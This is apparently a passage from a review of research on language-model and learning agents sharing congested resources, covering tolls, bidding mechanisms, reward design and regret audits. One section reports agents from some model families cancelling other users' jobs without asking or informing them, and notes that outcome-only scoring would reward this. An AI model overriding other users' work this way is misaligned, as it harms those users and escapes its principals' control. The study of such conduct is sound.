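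In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a game almost the same as the first of these. A trip takes 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, in proportion to the share of agents on the same road, so every trip takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly between the two roads. Every agent saw its own last five trips, and some also received a daily message.

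| Daily message | Average share on the busier road | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 73% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's quieter road | 63% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, and a warning that others may follow it | 96% | 95 minutes |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads every day. With the warning, almost every agent stayed on the same crowded road for 100 rounds, apparently because each expected the others to move to the quiet one. Any of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so no low-regret learner would have stayed that long.

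Warning only some of the agents worked much better than warning all of them. In groups of 20, where unwarned agents received yesterday's times, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were and 95 when all were. As with the private numbers, giving agents different inputs spread them out.

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini's trips under the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, stayed on one crowded road even when it received only the tip. Groups of 20 people averaged 62 minutes with or without the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

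These findings don't give a general rule for how to describe the past to agents. GPT-4o was steadier when it saw only its own choices, while GPT-5.4 mini swung most when it saw only its own trips. The experiments also differed in other ways. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and read its whole history, while GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning and saw five days of history. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a similar reversal outside congestion games, in experiments where agents moved around a circle after reading about the others' positions. Numerical summaries brought GPT-5.4 mini agents together and histograms did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents showed the opposite pattern when each move was large.

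Simulating ordinary learners could also mislead an operator about how language-model agents will behave. Reporting yesterday's times on both roads made the GPT agents fluctuate less, but it made a simple learning rule in the same game fluctuate much more.

### A token budget with several owners

The agents on the two servers all had the same goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent has a different user. In the main environment, four to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. Each researcher's agent learns from the user's opening message how much its jobs matter. For example, one user's results are for an executive review on Monday, while another says that Friday would be fine. A dashboard shows everyone's jobs and token use, but not how important each job is.

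In one scenario, four users have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds, they would use up the budget in a little over five hours, with most of them only about a third finished. Doing nothing is therefore close to the group's worst option, and somebody has to cancel jobs early. Each agent would presumably prefer to have another user's jobs cancelled.

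The researchers compared teams that could exchange messages, teams that could not, and a single coordinator that read every user's request. They scored each by the value of its finished work, as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan.

| Model | Silent team | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Messages helped, but teams that used them still achieved less than half as much as the coordinator. The coordinator benefits from knowing all the priorities and from being the only one expected to act. As with central training for self-driving cars, users must be willing to share information they might otherwise keep private.

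Larger teams scored lower, and a smaller share of their agents ever tried to change a job. That share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5 agents, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Paliskara and colleagues found that the lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, spending on jobs that never finished.

Part of the inactivity may come from the simulation. The agents take turns on one shared clock, so when one waits for up to an hour, that time also passes for all the others. With 16 agents, much of the night could pass before some had a turn. Agents on a real cluster would act in parallel. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so team size was not the only thing that changed.

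Some agents acted too freely. The cluster's rules let anyone cancel anyone's job. In an average run, agents from the GPT and Qwen families stopped between 3.9 and 7.1 jobs belonging to other users without asking or telling their owners. The average was 0.59 for Sonnet 5, and Opus 5 never did it. (Another language model judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

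Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, which makes sense when the budget can't cover everything and the other agents are idle. An overseer that looked only at the total value of finished work would therefore have rewarded agents for overriding other users.

### What a team lead adds

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Since leads that could only advise also helped, the teams seem to have lacked an agent responsible for setting priorities more than central control.

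Leads instructed to rank jobs strictly by value even outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in the largest teams. This comparison favors the leads, because they were told to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is also limited in places. In one version with four users, technical errors removed 121 of its 200 runs.

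A smaller experiment suggests that teams fall short because their agents don't know which work has priority. Four agents each tried to get a software fix tested and merged before a release, but the shared test machines could not handle every fix in time. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for the coordinators. When a lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the lowest-priority fix at the start, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 did about as well with the order alone and no lead. These improved teams ran only about five times per scenario.

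### When messages don't help

In a simulated clinic, talking to one another often did not help the agents. The calendar is full, and urgent patients call during the morning. To fit one in, an agent has to reschedule a routine appointment. Each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents.

Silent teams matched or beat teams with messages for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases and teams with messages in 69.5%. The exception was GPT-5.6 Terra, with 63.4% for silent teams and 66.6% for teams with messages. Silent agents could still read one another's notes on patients' records and see every booking, while the silent teams sharing the token budget had no equivalent. Agents may not need messages when a shared record contains what the next agent needs to know.

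When details about a patient arrived in several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed, so missing information was not its main problem. Its agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

The most successful instructions told agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what relatives told them, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% for their coordinators. But the coordinators never received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator with the same guidance. The selection of scenarios, however, favored the coordinators, because the researchers had kept only those in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator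 could do well.

Agents can also act before reading a relevant message. In a fourth environment, personal assistants filled a shared food order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as a cheap side dish instead of a full meal. The request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. The researchers reran failed cases with a software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the same cases unchanged. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference, with the request honoured in 47% of cases.

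## Prices, tolls and audits when the operator cannot see payoffs

The coordinators that helped language-model agents share a token budget could read what every user wanted. The operator of a road, an electrical transformer or a pool of servers usually sees only demand, but can still change what agents pay, what they aim for and whether their requests succeed.

### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

In Pigou's example, everyone takes the narrow road, although the average journey would be shortest if half the drivers took the wide one. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay it adds to everyone else's journey. Cui, Fazel and Du (2024), in *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give the standard formula. If a road has load x and delay c(x), the toll is

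x · c′(x)

where c′(x) is how steeply the delay rises with load. The narrow road's delay is x hours, so its slope is 1 and the toll is worth x hours of a driver's time. A driver now compares x + x on the narrow road with 1 on the wide road, and traffic settles at x = ½. A fixed toll worth half an hour has the same effect, because x + ½ = 1 also gives x = ½.

The toll cuts the average journey from 60 minutes to 45 but does not by itself make any driver better off. Drivers on the wide road still take an hour, while those on the narrow road take 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes to them. The whole gain goes to the operator as revenue, and drivers benefit only if the operator returns it to them in some form.

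Fudenberg and He (2026) point out in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* that the operator needs to know the slope of the delay and the efficient load to calculate the fixed toll. It also needs to know how much drivers would pay to save an hour, which is a private payoff. A wrong toll doesn't necessarily add much travel time. Fudenberg and He show that, with linear delays, the increase in total travel time is at most twice the largest error in any route's toll. The increase is far smaller in Pigou's example, where a toll of 0.4 instead of 0.5 puts 60% of drivers on the narrow road and adds 36 seconds to the average journey.

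However, the efficient load may be unsafe. If the narrow road can safely carry only 40% of the drivers, the efficient toll overloads it in every round. A toll of 0.6 would keep the road at that limit, also at a cost of 36 seconds per driver.

Travellers must also learn about a road before a toll on it can steer them well. Fudenberg and He study travellers who learn only from their own trips and choose the best long-run plan given their beliefs. As these travellers become more patient and make more trips, fixed marginal-cost tolls bring traffic to the efficient split. In one example, route B always takes half an hour, while route A takes either an hour or no time, and the chance of an hour's delay equals the share of travellers using A. A toll equivalent to 15 minutes of delay lowers A's share from ½ to the efficient ¼. But new travellers expect A to take 45 minutes on average. If they give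 each future trip less than half the weight of the one before, none ever tries A, so it stays empty even though it would have no delay.

### Finding a toll by trial and error

An operator that doesn't know the delays can guess a toll, watch the traffic and adjust. Suppose it wants 40% of drivers on Pigou's narrow road. A toll of 0.5 brings 50%, so it tries 0.75, which brings 25%. It then tries 0.625, halfway between the two, which brings 37.5%. Each trial halves the range that contains the right toll.

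In a larger network, a toll on one road pushes traffic onto others, so the operator cannot search for the right tolls one road at a time. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, solved this problem for any target flow that some set of tolls can produce. The target could be a fixed fraction of each road's capacity, which makes the method useful for safety as well as speed. The method searches over combinations of possible delay functions and tolls. Whenever the trial tolls miss the target, the operator uses the resulting traffic to rule out all the combinations on one side of a dividing plane. The number of trials grows only polynomially with network size, and the operator does not need to know the true delay functions.

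A search that takes a polynomial number of trials can still be slow. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that even for parallel roads with linear delays, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads. With 50 roads, one trial per road and four weeks for traffic to settle after each change, the search would take almost four years. The trials can also cause the overload the operator wants to prevent. In the search above, the first toll put 50% of drivers on a road that might safely carry only 40%.

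The method assumes that drivers settle completely before each observation. If they keep swinging between roads, as the 1,400 drivers did, an operator working from monthly averages could find a toll that seems to meet its target while one road or another is overloaded in every round.

Cui, Fazel and Du look for the most efficient toll when the operator has no target flow. Their operator sees the equilibrium load and delay on every road after each trial. For ten roads, with delays scaled between 0 and 1, a smoothness constant of 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, their bound on the number of trials is about 10,000, ignoring constants, which would take more than 800 years at one trial a month. They also note that marginal-cost tolls lose their efficiency guarantee in atomic games, where each agent noticeably affects the load.

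Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, adjust the toll continually instead of waiting for each trial to finish. In a routing game, their rule is

new toll = (1 − s) × old toll + s × current load × slope of the delay

where s is a step size. On Pigou's narrow road, with s = ¼ and drivers who settle between updates, the toll rises from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.44, and approaches 0.5. With s = 1, it jumps from 0 to 1, which empties the road. The next toll is therefore 0, everyone comes back, and the cycle repeats. A badly adjusted toll can thus cause the same swings as drivers who learn in steps that are too large.

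The convergence result requires the toll to change much more slowly than the drivers' behaviour. The drivers may use any learning rule that reaches equilibrium when the toll is fixed. The operator must observe the load on every road and know the local slope of the delay. In routing games, the tolls are guaranteed to converge only if they start close enough to the right values. Language-model agents may not reach equilibrium even under a fixed toll. Without a daily message, the copies of GPT-5.4 mini that shared two roads mostly changed roads every day, so an operator adjusting a toll slowly would have had no settled traffic to base it on.

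### Kelly's bids and shares

Frank Kelly proposed a mechanism in 1997 that lets the agents' bids set the price. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested it with language models. Agent i bids an amount x_i, which it pays whatever happens. If all the bids add up to X and the resource has capacity C, the agent receives

d_i = C · x_i / X

and the price per unit is X/C. The shares always add up to the capacity, so no set of bids can overload the resource, as long as the operator can hold each agent to its share. The operator doesn't need to know anyone's payoff.

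Sharing capacity in proportion to bids loses some efficiency because each agent knows that a higher bid raises the price it pays. Suppose one unit is available, and two agents value it at 2 and 1 per unit. At the Nash equilibrium they bid 4/9 and 2/9, so the first gets two thirds of the unit and the second gets one third. The total value is 5/3, or 83% of the 2 they would achieve if the first agent got everything. In the worst case, equilibrium achieves 75% of the best possible value.

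In the two-agent test by Yao and colleagues, both agents valued the resource at 2 per unit. At equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the unit, worth 1, and keeps 0.50 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.90. Either agent could then gain by bidding more. If one raised its bid to about 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1, it would keep 1.21 and leave the other with 0.35.

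The agents were copies of Gemini Pro in separate sessions, and neither knew the other's payoff. When prompted to maximise their profit in the current round only, they moved towards the Nash equilibrium. In the cooperative version, which lasted ten rounds, they lowered their bids and ended up near the best joint outcome. Their written reasoning shows that each agent assumed the other's payoff was like its own.

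### Can an operator rely on cooperation?

The wording of the cooperative prompt weakens this result. It stated that both agents would gain by lowering their bids together, and it instructed them to aim for low bids, signal this aim to each other and punish an opponent that exploited them. With a long horizon but without this advice, the agents changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their first moves.

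Cooperation also broke down in several situations that are common on shared infrastructure. When many agents saw only the sum of everyone's actions, they behaved erratically, although that sum was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. When agents' valuations differed greatly, they switched abruptly to selfish play. In a related game about production quantities, an agent began to defect in the ninth of ten rounds and played its selfish best response in the last.

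This kind of cooperation is also not always good for the operator. Two identical agents each get half the resource whether they both bid 0.5 or 0.1, so the lower bids only move money from the operator to the agents. Yao and colleagues count this as an efficiency gain because their measure leaves out the operator's revenue. The price also falls from 1 to 0.2, although each agent still values a unit at 2. An operator that used the price to decide whether to build more capacity would greatly underestimate scarcity.

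Agents may not cooperate without encouragement, even when cooperation would benefit them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes self-defeating overuse by four language-model agents sharing an energy reserve that refilled only if they used it moderately. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running, and none was told to protect the reserve.

### Rewriting the agents' rewards

An operator that supplies the agents' software can change what they want. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, start from a measure G of how well the whole system is doing. Giving every agent G as its reward aligns their goals but, as probably happened with the altruistic cars in Csömör, hides the effect of each agent's own choice. They instead give agent i

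G(what happened) − G(what happened, with agent i's action replaced by a fixed one)

The subtraction removes most of the noise from the other agents, much as rerunning the day without one car did at the yield sign.

Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a version of the El Farol problem in which 60 agents choose among seven nights. The shared reward G did badly in every variant. Replacing the agent's action with an average one gave the best results, but it requires attendance figures for all seven nights. Using staying at home as the fixed replacement requires only the attendance on the night the agent chose.

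The operator needs no private payoffs here because G depends only on attendance, but it has to choose G carefully. In the version where each agent attends one night a week, a night with y visitors adds y · exp(−y/3) to G, which is highest at three visitors. With 60 agents, G is highest when three visitors attend on each of six nights and the other 42 all attend on the seventh. If the bar could safely hold 20, agents that learned to maximize G perfectly would overload it one night every week. A safe design would have to include the capacity limit in G.

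### How much weight on the group?

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, calculate how much agents must care about the group to stop overloading a resource. Each of n agents requests an amount x_i, and X is the total. Its private reward is

R_i = x_i − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

Here β is the total harm to the group from each unit of demand above capacity, and the agents share this harm equally. Each agent puts weight λ on the group's average reward and 1 − λ on its own.

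Take five agents and β = 1.6. While the resource is overloaded, one more unit gains an agent 1 − 1.6/5 = 0.68 but changes the average reward by (1 − 1.6)/5 = −0.12. The agent has no reason to ask for more once 0.68(1 − λ) − 0.12λ is zero or less, which requires λ to be at least 0.85. The general threshold is

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1)

It falls to 0.5 if β is 3. With β = 1.6 and 100 agents, it rises to 0.994, so agents in a large group would have to ignore their own rewards almost completely.

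In simulations with five small language models, overload fell sharply as λ approached 0.85. This is limited evidence about how language models behave, because the models only helped to propose requests, and a formula scored the proposals and picked one. The formula's private score was the size of the request and left out the agent's share of the harm. So the point at which agents switched depended on how the researchers scaled the two scores as well as on the theorem.

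An overseer that sees only demand cannot determine an agent's weight λ. If the resource is overloaded, the overseer can infer that some weights are too low or that the agents have misjudged each other's demand. If demand is moderate, the agents may have high weights or may have little work that week. Checking the weight requires access to the software that makes the decision, so the developer, a platform that runs every agent, or an auditor with permission to inspect the running system could do it. An agent's owner has a motive to lower the weight after the inspection, because each extra unit during an overload earns that agent 0.68 while the five agents together lose 0.6.

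### If everyone did the same

In a Kantian equilibrium, an idea from the economist John Roemer, each agent chooses the action it would want all the agents to choose. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns this into a learning rule. Each agent sees the shared state, its own reward and one extra bit indicating whether all the agents have just taken the same action. It updates its estimates only when they have, so it learns what happens when everyone acts alike.

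The test of Kant-Q used a simulated lake where the fish left at the end of each month double in number, up to a maximum. Five agents shared the lake, which started full at 100 tons. Kant-Q agents learned to take 10 tons each a month, which the lake could replace, and each caught 120 tons in a year. Independent Q-learners asked for an average of 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month, ending with 20 tons each. Kant-Q also worked with 200 agents.

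These agents aren't fully independent. To learn efficiently, they used a common random seed so that they all tried the same action at the same time. When five agents explored separately, they rarely chose the same action, and the lake lasted 5.4 months on average. The method also requires all agents to have the same options and payoffs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't detect or punish an agent that takes more than the others.

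Kantian reasoning suits decisions about how much to take better than decisions about which resource to use, because sending all agents to the same resource makes crowding worse when they need to spread out. In the example with three agents and two servers, agents who must all do the same thing prefer server A, at a cost of 3 each, to server B, at a cost of 6 each. But the selfish 2–1 split costs them only 2 each.

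Language models can follow such a rule when a prompt describes it. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* tested this on agents sharing limited computing resources and found that the approach can help. But the results depended on how the prompt specified the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes did better than stronger ones.

### What demand reveals about hidden payoffs

An operator could set better prices if it knew the agents' payoffs, but it may not be able to work these out from behaviour alone. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) notes that many different games fit any observed equilibrium, including games in which every outcome is worth the same to everyone.

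An operator who cannot see payoffs can estimate the set of all payoffs consistent with the observed play. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, do this for two players at or near equilibrium. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, instead look for the payoffs under which players could have gained least by deviating. In their simulated market, this method remained accurate when the observations were noisy or inconsistent.

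In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assume only that agents have low regret, not that they have reached equilibrium. For each possible value v, they calculate how much regret the agent would have had if v were its true value, which gives a set of value and regret pairs.

Suppose the price of a charging slot is 1 in half of all rounds and 3 in the rest, and a car buys only the cheap slots. If the car values a slot at v, it earns an average of (v − 1)/2 per round. Always buying would earn v − 2, and never buying would earn 0. The car therefore has no regret if v is between 1 and 3. If we allow regret of up to 0.25 per round, v can be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) instead picks the value with the lowest regret, which here is 2.

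When Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to Microsoft's search advertising auctions, they found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% less than a click was worth to them. The bids for some listings fitted the best-response assumption almost exactly, but for most listings the regret was well above zero, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning. The method needs enough data to calculate what each alternative bid would have earned, and an auctioneer has far more of this data than an operator that sees only total load.

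An operator can learn more by experimenting with payments. In the server game, an agent on A has a cost of 2 and would have a cost of 4 on B, so a payment of slightly more than 2 for using B should make it move. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, point out that this test fails with learning agents because they also react to past payments. Their operator instead keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. The average payments eventually cancel the differences between the agent's options, which reveals those differences. The number of rounds needed grows as a power of the number of joint actions, which is about 206 trillion for 30 agents choosing among three servers.

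Zhang and colleagues show that even with unlimited data on an agent's behaviour, an operator can learn only how the agent's payoffs differ between its own options, not how much harm it suffers whatever it does. Suppose a household's lights dim whenever its neighbours overload the transformer, whether or not the household is charging a car. Its charging decisions will not reveal how much it minds. But a marginal-cost toll on the neighbours should include this kind of harm, so the operator would have to measure it in some other way.

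### Regret audits

A regulator can also use regret to check sellers' behaviour. Hartline, Long and Zhang (*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024) designed an audit for sellers whose pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high. The audit uses calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is stricter than the regret used so far. If a seller charged 3 on some days and 5 on others, the audit measures how much it would have gained by replacing every 3 with one other price and every 5 with another. A competitive seller should have little to gain from such changes.

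The audit needs a log of the prices charged, the resulting sales and the probabilities with which the algorithm chose each price, but not the algorithm's source code. Every price must have had some chance of being chosen. The auditor needs only a range for the seller's costs, and the seller passes if any cost in that range gives low regret. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can therefore pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. An agent on a shared server could similarly act as if its jobs were more urgent than they are.

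Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the need to try every price by assuming the worst about the untested ones. They also showed that ordinary regret is too weak a standard, because a seller can lure many low-regret algorithms into charging high prices while both sellers have low ordinary regret. Hidden costs remained a problem, since some Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs precisely but passed when it allowed for a wide range of possible costs.

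Auditing may also take a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives a bound on the number of rounds needed for a test that passes algorithms with regret up to a target and fails those with more than twice the target. With ten price levels, a top price of 1, at least a 1% chance of trying each price and a target of 0.05, the bound is 400 million rounds before constants and a logarithmic factor. An agent that made one decision every 15 minutes would take more than 11,000 years to complete that many rounds, although a real test may need far fewer.

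Auditing each agent separately does not show whether the agents act together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that an audit lenient enough to pass an honest but noisy market also passes sellers that coordinate their random variation. On a shared resource, such coordination could push many requests into the same round while each agent's record looked normal.

### Zero regret and constant overload

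A more basic problem is that a regret audit measures whether an agent served its own interests. Self-interested behavior is evidence of competition in a market, but it can cause the overload on a shared resource.

Suppose the five agents in the game of Mumcu and Yilmaz share a capacity of 20, β is 1.6, and each may request up to 10 units. If they all request 10, demand is 50 and each earns 10 − 0.32 × 30 = 0.4. If only one agent cut its request to 4, it would earn −3.68. Requesting 10 is therefore the best response in every round, and all five agents have zero regret, even by the stricter measure. They pass the audit even though demand is two and a half times capacity. If all five requested 4 units, each would earn 4 and demand would equal capacity.

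The audit would even single out the wrong agent. An agent that kept its request at 4 while the others took 10 would have a regret of 4.08 per round and would fail.

A price can make the audit useful again. If the operator charges more than 0.68 for each unit requested during an overload, every agent gains by cutting back, and persistent overload becomes a sign of high regret. But to set that charge, the operator must know how much the agents value a unit, which is the private information it lacks.

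### Refusing excess requests

With a hard admission limit, the operator accepts requests up to the capacity and refuses the rest. It has to know the capacity and be able to enforce refusals, but it doesn't need to know the payoffs, and the agents don't need to learn, cooperate or reach an equilibrium.

A limit on the catch has to leave enough fish for the lake to refill. In the fishery of Bharadwaj and colleagues, agents that together ask for more fish than the lake holds get them one ton at a time, in random order, until none are left. This rationing keeps the total catch within the stock, but the agents can still empty the lake. If the operator instead capped each month's total catch at half the stock, the lake would refill. Five agents asking for 50 tons each would then get an average of 10 tons each from a full lake, as much as the Kant-Q agents caught, without having to learn anything.

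Deciding whom to refuse is harder. Suppose a server has two places, and three agents value a place at 10, 1 and 1. A lottery produces a total value of 8 on average, while the best choice produces 11. The operator could ask the agents how urgent their jobs are, but they would have reason to exaggerate. Kelly's bids make exaggeration expensive when the operator can divide the resource, but they favour agents with more money. Serving whoever asks first favours fast software, and giving every agent an equal share encourages owners to register several agents.

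Refusals also distort the operator's estimate of demand. As at the charging site, random refusals can make a request worthwhile even when demand is far above capacity. Agents may also request more than they need, or ask again after every refusal. The number of refused requests can then greatly overstate the capacity shortage.
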